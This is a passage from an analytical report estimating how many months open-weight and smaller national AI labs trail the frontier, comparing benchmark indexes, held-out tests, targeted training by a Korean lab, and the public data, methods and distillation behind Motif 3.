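From January 2025 to June 2026 the lag grew from two months to almost nine, and then Kimi K3 cut it to five. A typical score in the table is uncertain by about two points, equivalent to a bit less than two months, so small changes in the lag may just be measurement error. The overall rise up to June 2026 is too large to explain that way. Kimi K3 may be the start of a real recovery, but it is a single model. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot's scores have risen by 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the frontier's pace, which would leave the gap unchanged.

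Extrapolating the AAII suggests a much faster catch-up than extrapolating the ECI. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the AAII but never on the ECI. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended the shrinking AAII lag in a straight line and found that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026. The company was half joking, and it repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks to show that one index is not enough to judge the gap. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

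### Does the catch-up time halve with each era?

Cloutier and colleagues make the bolder claim that open-weight models take half as long to catch up with closed models in each new era of language models. They divide the history of these models into three eras, early scaling, reasoning and agents, because the benchmarks of one era become too easy in the next. For each era, they picked a set of benchmarks, set the best result to 100 and averaged the scores. They then measured how long open-weight models took to match the era's first leading closed model.

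In the first era, Llama 3.1-405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months counting from March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. In the reasoning era, the updated DeepSeek-R1 took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview. In the agent era, catching up took 4.8 or 6 months, depending on which of two starting models is used.

One way to test the claim is to keep their starting models and look up on the ECI when an open-weight model first scored higher:

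| Era | Starting model | Months, Cloutier and colleagues | Months on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | About 17 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 5 (Llama 2-70B) or 14 (Mixtral 8x22B) |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | 8.5 (DeepSeek-R1, updated) | 4.3 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 (Kimi K2.6) | 4.4 (GLM-5.1) |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | 6 (GLM-5.2) | 7.1 (Kimi K3) |

The first row has two ECI results because OpenAI improved GPT-3.5 Turbo during 2023. Llama 2-70B scored slightly higher than the June version, but no open model beat the November version until April 2024. Measured by the ECI, the gap did not shorten between the reasoning and agent eras.

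The choice of starting model matters just as much. GPT-4o was also a leading model of the first era, and DeepSeek-V3 came within 1.4 points of it after 7.5 months on Cloutier and colleagues' composite. Measured from GPT-4o, catch-up in the first era would have been faster than in the second. They date the agent era from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but Anthropic had released its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. Starting from Claude Opus 4, released that same month, the catch-up time on the ECI is only about two months.

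Three eras give only two changes to compare, and the second is a fall of 44% or 29%, depending on which agent-era model one uses. That is too little evidence to conclude that catch-up time halves each era, or to forecast that the next catch-up will take two or three months. A more believable pattern is that a leader introduces a new kind of model and pulls ahead, then the others work out how it did so and close most of the gap. In the last two eras that took between four and nine months.

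### The autumn of 2026

The most recent estimates are no lower than those from the summer. Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, or about three months. He apparently used the Progress Index, since EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives the same number and refers to that index. He puts Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind, or nearly six months, which is within the range of three to seven months estimated from Amazon's own tests.

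Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further post-trained version of Kimi K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it scored above GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only in September, on the AAII. Even so, EconoTimes put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points below the best closed models on the AAII in December.

Tests of narrower skills show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that in October the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photos of half-built IKEA products. The best score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag can mean a large difference in what a model can do.

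### A range for the best followers, and for small national labs

The table collects the main estimates of backward lag. The Lyptus Research estimate, reported by The Decoder, compares the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. Tom's Hardware reported the Mozilla estimate in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

| Estimate | Measure | Period or model | Lag (months) |
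|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI | 2023 to Oct 2025 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | ECI | Jan to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, China only | ECI | Since 2023 | 7 |
| yaroslavvb | AAII | Apr to June 2026 | 2.2 to 3.4 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Agent benchmarks | Apr to June 2026 | 4.8 to 6 |
| CAISI | Its own tests | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| scaling01 | AAII | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 2.9 |
| scaling01 | ECI, preliminary | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 6.1 |
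| Lyptus Research | Cybersecurity | Early 2026 | 5.7 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | Sept 2026 | 7 |
| Mozilla | Not specified | About Sept 2026 | 4 |
| Raschka | Progress Index, apparently | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.1 |

By nearly all of these estimates, the best followers are three to seven months behind. The gap is closer to three months in coding and agent work, and closer to seven in cybersecurity and visual reasoning. For general capability, five or six months is a reasonable single figure. The estimates below three months all come from the AAII, and most of them count from the nearest better model on a release day, which gives the shortest possible gap.

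Small national labs are much further back. On the AAII, Motif's three Korean rivals were more than eight months behind. None of the four Korean models has an ECI score in Epoch's September data, but some models with similar AAII scores do:

| Model | AAII 4.1.1 | ECI | Lag on the ECI trend at release (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.3 | 149.2 | 9.3 |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | 42.3 | 148.7 | 12.4 |
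| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 38.3 | 143.1 | 15.8 |

Upstage's Solar Open 2 scores 37 on the AAII, closest to Nemotron 3 Ultra, so it may well be 16 months behind on the ECI. SK Telecom and LG would be further behind. Mistral, which is much richer than most national labs, was 15 months behind on the ECI in April 2026 with Mistral Medium 3.5.

By the same reasoning, Motif 3 would score about 150 on the ECI, slightly above DeepSeek V4 Pro and level with GPT-5, which was a year old when Motif released the final model. This is a rough guess, because the two indexes reward different skills, but it suggests that Motif's lag, which is six months on the AAII, could be closer to 12 on a broader measure. A typical small national lab with a serious model is probably 8 to 16 months behind the frontier, or roughly half a year to a year further back than the best Chinese labs.

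## Do benchmark scores overstate what a follower can do?

Many of the tests behind these lags are public, so a developer can train a model for them, on purpose or by accident. Followers tend to look stronger on public tests than on held-out ones, whose questions stay private. The difference is several months on the AAII, but lags measured on the ECI seem to need little correction.

### Public tests and held-out tests

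Scores on a public test can overstate a model's ability for two reasons. The questions and answers may get into the training text, which is called contamination. The developer may also train the model on tasks that closely resemble the test, so that it improves more at those tasks than at anything else. Keeping the questions private largely prevents contamination and makes the second problem less likely.

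In 2026 a group of analysts compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. They set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model crossed each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them 4.3 months later. Across about 110 such crossings, the gap was 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Both gaps had been smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had grown since.

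Secrecy may not explain the whole difference, because three other factors could make the private gap look too long. All three benchmarks that the analysts classed as reasoning tests were private, so followers may just be weaker at reasoning. OpenAI also had some access to FrontierMath, a private set of very hard mathematics problems, which could have raised its scores. And testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup can lower the score. This problem is common enough that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index of how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves.

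Another check is to give models a new edition of the same test. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination changes every year, and human contestants did slightly better on the 2025 edition than on the 2024 one. In one set of test runs, seven Chinese models scored 21% lower on average on the newer edition, while twelve Western models scored 10% lower. Two other testers used weaker models. One found a smaller gap between the two groups (19% against 16%), and the other found almost none (11.2% against 10.8%). This is weak evidence that Chinese models handle new questions less well.

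### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US testing centre CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

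CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains, two of which were held out. One is PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting command-line programs in another programming language. The other is a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which only a few outside parties may have seen.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
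| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
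| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

CAISI combined the results using a simpler version of the ECI's formula that leaves out the slope. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over DeepSeek multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

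Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that only three tests produce the large gap: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The scores in the table support this. DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 41% on those three and Opus 4.6 averages 56%, while on the other six DeepSeek averages 88% and Opus 87%. The three tests also carry about half the total weight, because CAISI weights the five domains equally and two of the three are the only tests in their domains.

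That doesn't make the three disputed tests wrong. All the models score above 90% on the mathematics tests, so those tests can't distinguish between them, while the other three leave plenty of room for higher scores. DeepSeek had not reported results on any of the three, though CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, so it may not have trained with them in mind.

Brand and Lambert also criticise how CAISI ran the tests. CAISI gave DeepSeek only a sample of the cybersecurity tasks and estimated its results on the rest, and it scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the official leaderboard. The scoring difference matters little for the comparison because it lowered the American models' results too. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 79% in CAISI's test and 85% on the leaderboard.

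Brand and Lambert's objection to the agent setup is more serious. CAISI ran every model in the same simple program with a fixed token budget, instead of in tools such as Claude Code, which the models are trained to use. They point out that developers had moved Bun, a large software project, from one programming language to another with a million lines of changes, so low scores on PortBench understate what models can do with good tools. Better tools would shorten the measured lag only if they helped DeepSeek more than its rivals. Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones than Lambert does.

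The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* adds that CAISI, as a government body, probably has a political agenda. But CAISI took some precautions by committing to its benchmarks before it saw the results, running the model on servers it controlled, and reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond. The ECI trend line also gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a lag of about nine months, so CAISI's figure is not an outlier.

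### CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2

Two months later, Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would have made the lag two months at most. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6. It roughly matched the leading models on graduate-level science and competition mathematics, but CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and the scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

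GLM-5.2 scored seven points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on the AAII (51 versus 44) but did no better on PortBench, a held-out coding test. Opus 4.8, from a leading developer, also scored almost exactly the same on PortBench (60.7%) as Opus 4.6, so PortBench may just not measure whatever these newer models do better.

### Kimi K3's uneven results

Kimi K3 ranked third on the AAII in July 2026, behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it fell well behind the leading US models on narrower tests. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32% on ExploitBench, a hard cybersecurity benchmark with 41 tasks. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a 32-step simulated exercise, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models.

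Most of the 44-point gap on ExploitBench came from a recent jump by the leaders, so it need not mean a long lag. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, Opus 4.8 scored 38% on this benchmark and GPT-5.5 41%, which puts Kimi K3 only six to nine points below models from April and May. This comparison is approximate, because GLM-5.2's score differs by three points between the two reports. The evaluators also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users of those models would not get all of the capability the test measured.

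Kimi K3 was clearly further behind in mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%. scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 was also behind GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, which puts its lag there at more than seven months.

Yet Kimi K3 led Arena's front-end coding test, where people vote on web pages that models built, with a rating of 1,679 to Claude Fable 5's 1,631. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means voters would prefer Kimi K3's page to Claude Fable 5's about 57% of the time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

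Before Kimi K3, followers came closer to the leading models on some benchmarks than on others. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, compared with 89.8% for GPT-5. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 56.2%, compared with 63.0% for GPT-5.

The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, which would contain little about cybersecurity because Anthropic blocks requests on that subject. That is speculation, and it would not explain the weakness in mathematics. Followers also do not always do badly on private tests. On AA-Briefcase, the private set of long office projects, Kimi K3 came second only to Claude Fable 5, which was then five weeks old.

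### Motif and its data supplier

The dispute over AfterQuery, Motif 3's data supplier, shows how a developer can aim training at particular tests. When AfterQuery announced the partnership, it highlighted the model's results on τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ²-Bench Telecom and SWE-bench Verified. Seo Hyo-bin points out that τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench are part of the AAII. Motif 3 was unusually strong on those two tests and did about as well as its Chinese rivals on the other two.

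People in the industry call this kind of work "benchmaxxing" when the aim is a high score on chosen benchmarks. AfterQuery had reportedly offered such help to teams in the Korean contest around the time of a machine-learning conference in July. One critic told Seo that Motif should explain how it had used the data, in addition to providing the before-and-after scores that rivals had asked for. The critic added that SK Telecom had openly included its data supplier, Selectstar, in its consortium.

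Junghwan Lim, Motif's chief executive, replied that AfterQuery sells data for many kinds of agent tasks and that a generally useful model needs such data. He said that if the score then rises by a point or two, it is because the model has become a better agent. The ministry said the controversy had not affected its evaluation, according to *Reason for AAII No. 1 Motif’s Elimination* (Kim, 2026).

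Lim and his critics could both be right. A model that practises banking tasks gets better at them, and the score should rise. But a general index also depends on whether the skill carries over to tasks unlike the practice. Scores from before and after the partnership would help answer this only if they included tests that AfterQuery had not targeted.

If Motif 3 had matched the Chinese models' averages on τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench, it would have scored 43.7 overall, a level the frontier passed in late December 2025. Its lag would then have been a little under eight months instead of six. Targeted practice therefore shortened the measured lag by at most about two months, unless it also helped on other tests or the Chinese models had benefited from similar practice.

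AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, provides some evidence that Motif 3's index score does not overstate its ability. The test's tasks are private, and it was not yet part of the index when Motif 3 came out. Artificial Analysis rates Motif 3 at 992 on the test and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a similar index score, at 815. If the two ratings are on the same scale, Motif 3 did better than Kimi K2.6 on unseen office work.

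### Leaders train for tests too

American labs buy the same kind of help. According to Sacra's *AfterQuery Uses Public Research*, AfterQuery makes training data and has co-created several benchmarks. Its customers include every frontier lab in the United States. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that leading labs pay enormous sums for new training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises by trial and error. Followers buy these environments later at a steep discount.

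Lambert presumes that Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than American labs do, but he says their models are genuinely strong. His main example of misleading scores comes from a leading lab. Google's Gemini 3 did superbly on benchmarks but had little presence in agent work.

Companies also use followers' models for real work. By August 2026 Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. Less than a year earlier, Kimi K2 Thinking had drawn only a tenth as many first-month downloads as DeepSeek-R1.

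Low prices explain some of this demand. In *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark*, Brown (2026) tested models on 201 questions about the data warehouse of his own company, ClickHouse. Five of the ten most accurate models were open-weight, although Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 76.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 11 points lower than Fable 5.1, but the whole test cost $1 with Flash and $52 with Fable. Many customers would accept that trade, so high usage shows that a model is good enough for a job, but not that it equals the leader.

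User evaluations can't simply replace benchmarks either. Cloutier and colleagues' firm prefers Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their own tests. They attribute the difference partly to the limits of benchmarks and partly to the better tools Anthropic has built around its model. A user's judgment therefore reflects these tools as well as the model. Familiar names can also influence users, as they may have in Motif's user tests.

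### Models that the leaders have not released

The leaders' delays in releasing finished models hide another part of the gap. Followers have delays of their own, so only the difference counts:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

Anthropic may have waited 114 days between finishing Mythos and releasing Claude Fable 5. If the leader waits that long and the follower waits 30 days, the lag grows by 84 days. If the leader waits only six weeks, the lag grows by 12 days. The 30 days are a guess, because followers rarely disclose when they finished training.

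The backward lag depends on the release delay of the first model to reach the follower's level, which may not be the leader's most impressive model. Kimi K3's shortest lag on the ECI is 4.4 months, measured from the release of GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026. Measuring from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff already had the stronger Mythos Preview, adds only nine days, for a lag of 4.7 months. The correction should probably be larger, because OpenAI must have finished GPT-5.4 Pro some time before releasing it.

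Unreleased models matter more for the capability gap. In July, scaling01 presumed that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 and were holding them back because of legal uncertainty. If so, comparisons of Kimi K3 with the best public models were comparisons with the leaders' previous generation.

### How many months to add

DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 both have lags on the AAII, on the ECI and in CAISI's tests, so they show how much a lag on each index needs correcting. All figures are in months:

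| Model | AAII | ECI trend line | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 | 9.3 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 6 |

CAISI's lags are about three to six months longer than those on the AAII, which fits the four months or so between public and private tests in the comparison of 17 benchmarks. They are no longer than the lags on the ECI, probably because the ECI already includes hard and partly private tests such as FrontierMath. Two models are a small sample, and CAISI's choice of tests affects the result. Still, these are the most plausible corrections:

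| Correction | Months to add |
|---|---|
| Broader and held-out tests, starting from the AAII | 3 to 6 |
| Broader and held-out tests, starting from the ECI | About 0 |
| Training for particular tests, in Motif 3's case | 0 to 2 |
| Models that the leaders have not released | 0.5 to 3 |

Held-out tests already remove most of the effect of targeted training, so the allowance for it should not be added to the first correction. Motif 3's lag behind the best released models is six months on the AAII and nine to twelve months when corrected. Counting the leaders' unreleased models as well would make the lag roughly ten to fifteen months.

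## Where does a follower's capability come from?

Even if the true lag is nine to twelve months, Motif 3 is a strong model for a team of about 30 people. The team could build it because much of what is needed to build a language model is public. Nvidia had released most of the training text, other labs had described most of the methods, and other companies' models had generated many of the examples used to train Motif 3 to act as an assistant. Motif added some improvements of its own and a lot of engineering.

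### Training text from Nvidia

About 70% of Motif 3's pretraining text, or nearly 9 trillion tokens, came from Nemotron, a collection of datasets that Nvidia gives away. It contains web pages, code, mathematics, legal texts, and questions with worked answers. According to the technical report, *Motif 3*, the company filtered parts of the collection further and gathered most of the remaining 30% itself.

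Language models wrote a large part of Nemotron. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 Release* gives a breakdown for the edition of August 2025, which has about 6.6 trillion tokens:

| Text | Tokens (billions) | Model that wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 3,360 | None |
| Reworded web pages, questions and answers, translations | 1,629 | Mistral NeMo 12B |
| More of the same | 879 | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
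| Worked examples in mathematics, code and general knowledge | 511 | Several, including Qwen and DeepSeek models |
| Mathematics from web pages | 206 | None, though a model cleaned it up |

Models therefore generated about 46% of this edition of Nemotron. If the Nemotron data that Motif used had the same make-up, models generated about a third of Motif 3's pretraining text. This is a rough guess, because Motif also used later editions.

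Nvidia had Mistral NeMo and the Qwen model reword existing pages, and most of the knowledge still comes from the original pages. Mistral NeMo has only 12 billion parameters, and the Qwen model uses 3 billion at a time. Both are far weaker than Motif 3, so using their output is less like copying a stronger model than it sounds. Rewording removes noise from poor pages and turns good ones into several different texts, according to *Nemotron-H* (2025), Nvidia's report on an earlier family of models.

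Writing this text was cheap, too. A model needs about two operations per active parameter to produce a token, so the two models together used about

2 × (12 × 10⁹) × (1.63 × 10¹²) + 2 × (3 × 10⁹) × (0.88 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.4 × 10²² FLOP

This is less than 5% of Motif 3's pretraining compute, although reading the original pages would add to it. It is harder to find out which kinds of text help, and Motif got the data without having to run the trials this takes. Nvidia describes several such trials in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). In one, Nvidia added questions about facts from Wikipedia to the last 100 billion tokens of a small model's training, and the model's score on a test of factual recall rose from 40% to 50%. In another, new legal datasets raised the average score on legal tasks from 65% to 75%.

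Motif 3 also had some preparation for benchmarks before its data supplier AfterQuery was involved, because Motif used a dataset of benchmark-style questions published by Nvidia. Nvidia generated these questions in the style of the training questions from many public benchmarks, without using the test questions. Adding them to a model's training data raised its score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, from 31% to 42%, but raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a broader knowledge test, by only two points. The uneven gain suggests that part of the improvement came from familiarity with the type of question.

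Free data can't explain Motif's lead over other small labs, because those labs can download it too. Nvidia's web and code datasets make up at least 28% of the training text for the model in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). Another sovereign model, *EngGPT2* (2026), was trained using worked examples from Nvidia's Nemotron data. The paper notes that anyone who publishes a model trained on these examples may have to follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

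Nvidia's own model is the best test of what the data can do alone. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 55 billion active parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly seven times as much as Motif 3. Before post-training it was the better model, scoring 79% on MMLU-Pro and 82% on the mathematics test MATH, compared with 69% and 71% for Motif 3. The two companies' test conditions differ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain gaps of ten points. Yet the finished Motif 3 scored almost nine points higher on the AAII, so Motif must have gained most of this advantage in post-training.

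### Methods from other labs

Motif 3 combines methods that other developers had already published:

| Method | What it saves or adds | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | Saves memory when the model reads and writes long texts | DeepSeek, 2024 |
| Constrained hyper-connections | Add parallel paths between layers | DeepSeek, December 2025 |
| Muon | Learns more from each token and saves memory | Keller Jordan and colleagues, 2024 |
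| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, by the GRPO algorithm | Replaces human graders with automatic checks | DeepSeek, 2024 |
| Multi-teacher distillation | Merges specialist models into one | Xiaomi, January 2026, and Nvidia, June 2026 |

Latent attention reduces the memory a model needs. To avoid repeating work, a model stores numbers for every token it has already read. In Motif 3, each layer would normally store 16 × (192 + 128) = 5,120 numbers per token. With latent attention, it stores 512 numbers that hold a compressed version, plus 64 that record position, which is about a ninth as many in total.

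In an ordinary network, each layer adds its result to a single running list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. Hyper-connections keep several lists (four in Motif 3), and the network learns how to mix them. DeepSeek's version constrains the matrix of mixing weights so that every row and column sums to one, which stops the numbers from growing out of control.

Muon is an algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. It evens out each adjustment so that a few directions do not dominate the others. It stores one running average per parameter, while the more common AdamW stores two. Sirovatka and colleagues, who used Muon for Arcee's models, say it also helps a model learn more from the same text.

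GRPO trains a model from automatic checks by having it attempt each problem several times and comparing the attempts' scores, so it doesn't need a second network to predict how well the model should do. Motif compares each attempt with the average of the others. If two of eight attempts succeed, earning 1 point each, and the other six earn nothing, a success gets 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and a failure gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Motif therefore tried each problem four to eight times in advance and discarded those that the model never solved or solved too easily.

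Multi-teacher distillation gives much denser feedback than reinforcement learning, where a 10,000-token attempt may get a single score at the end. In distillation, a specialist model can score every token. Training the specialists separately also keeps very different tasks from interfering with each other. Nvidia merged more than ten specialists into Nemotron 3 Ultra this way.

Nearly all these methods came from labs that were also behind the frontier. Motif learned quickly, mainly from Chinese followers that publish their work. It began training with the constrained hyper-connections only a few months after DeepSeek described them.

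### What Motif added

Motif's main contribution is its attention design, which builds on an earlier idea called differential attention. For each token, the model computes

output = signal − λ × noise

where *signal* and *noise* are the results of two attention patterns, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model chooses afresh for each token. The subtraction cancels out irrelevant context. The original version divided the attention heads, the units that compute these patterns, equally between signal and noise. Motif uses 64 for signal and 16 for noise.

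In Motif's 10-billion-parameter trial, its design needed 9.2% fewer tokens than DeepSeek's to reach a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 3.2, which makes training 1 / (1 − 0.092) = 1.10 times as efficient. At that loss, a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^3.2 ≈ 25 equally likely tokens. A model reaches that level early in training, so the saving over a full run of a model 30 times as large could be smaller or larger.

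Motif's tokenizer, which uses a published method, may have made training another 1.2 times as efficient by splitting the text into fewer tokens. This figure is optimistic, because Arcee got no matching gain in performance. Even if it is correct, the two improvements together make training only about 1.3 times as efficient.

Much of Motif's other original work was making borrowed methods fit together. For instance, when a model is trained with Muon, attention scores tend to grow too large. Moonshot had published a fix that shrinks the query and key parameters by equal factors whenever a score passes a limit. But in Motif 3, five query heads share each key head. In preliminary experiments, the equal split kept shrinking the shared keys faster than training could restore them, until they were close to zero.

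Motif gave the keys a smaller part of the correction:

r = 1 / (1 + √5) ≈ 0.31

A score that is twice the limit has to be halved, which the equal split would do by multiplying the keys and the queries by 0.71 each. Motif instead multiplies the keys by 0.5^0.31 = 0.81 and the queries by 0.5^0.69 = 0.62, which also halves the score. Motif also had to change DeepSeek's hyper-connections, which can multiply a layer's output by up to two. In a network as deep as Motif 3 this led to extreme values, so Motif gradually lowered the maximum to one.

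### How distillation works

The remaining source of capability is other models' answers. Distillation from a stronger model, the teacher, to a weaker one, the student, usually works like this:

1. The lab collects questions and tasks, preferably ones whose results a program can check.
2. The teacher answers them and writes out its reasoning.
3. The lab discards bad answers, such as programs that fail their tests.
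4. The student trains on the remaining answers by learning to predict each next token, as in pretraining.

A lab that can run the teacher itself can also use the teacher's probabilities. At each point in the text, the student then minimises

loss = −Σ p(token) × log q(token)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the teacher gave "so" a probability of 60% and "therefore" 40%, the student learns that both were reasonable. From text alone it learns only the word that the teacher wrote. Strictly speaking, only the version with probabilities is distillation, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out, but most people use the word for both.

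Distillation is cheap because the student doesn't have to discover the answers. A model that solves one problem in a hundred by trial and error wastes most of its attempts, while a good teacher supplies a usable solution to most problems straight away. The quantities of text are small as well. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen models with about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. One pass over them with a student of 32 billion parameters takes

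6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

At 30% utilisation and the prices assumed for Motif's cluster, this costs about $1,600. Using R1 to write the examples adds less than 50% to the compute. These figures don't include pretraining the student model, which Alibaba had already paid for.

The results depend strongly on the size of the student:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
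|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but little of its ability on GPQA, where guessing alone gives 25%. A small model can apparently learn to work through a familiar kind of problem, but it can't hold as much scientific knowledge. Judging distillation by MATH alone would therefore overrate it. Epoch AI estimates that on GPQA the distilled models matched other models with several times more pretraining compute, and that on MATH they matched models with roughly hundreds of times more.

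### Whose answers taught Motif 3?

Motif reports that it distilled its own seven specialist models into the final model. A lab can't gain skills from outside this way, because its specialists must first learn them, mostly by reinforcement learning. Distilling another company's model can give a lab skills it never developed.

Motif 3 also benefited indirectly from that second kind. Before training the specialists, Motif taught the model on examples taken mainly from Nvidia's public post-training data, many of them written by other companies' models. One of Motif's sources, *Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), contains 207,489 attempts by the Chinese models MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B to repair real software. Training on these attempts raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 61.7%.

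Another of its sources, *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026), covers command-line work and reports raising a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 3.4% to 27.4%. The paper's examples use Terminus 2, a simple program through which a model operates a computer, and Motif later used the same program to run Terminal-Bench. This isn't improper, since Terminus 2 is the benchmark's standard program, but practice with it should help a model's score.

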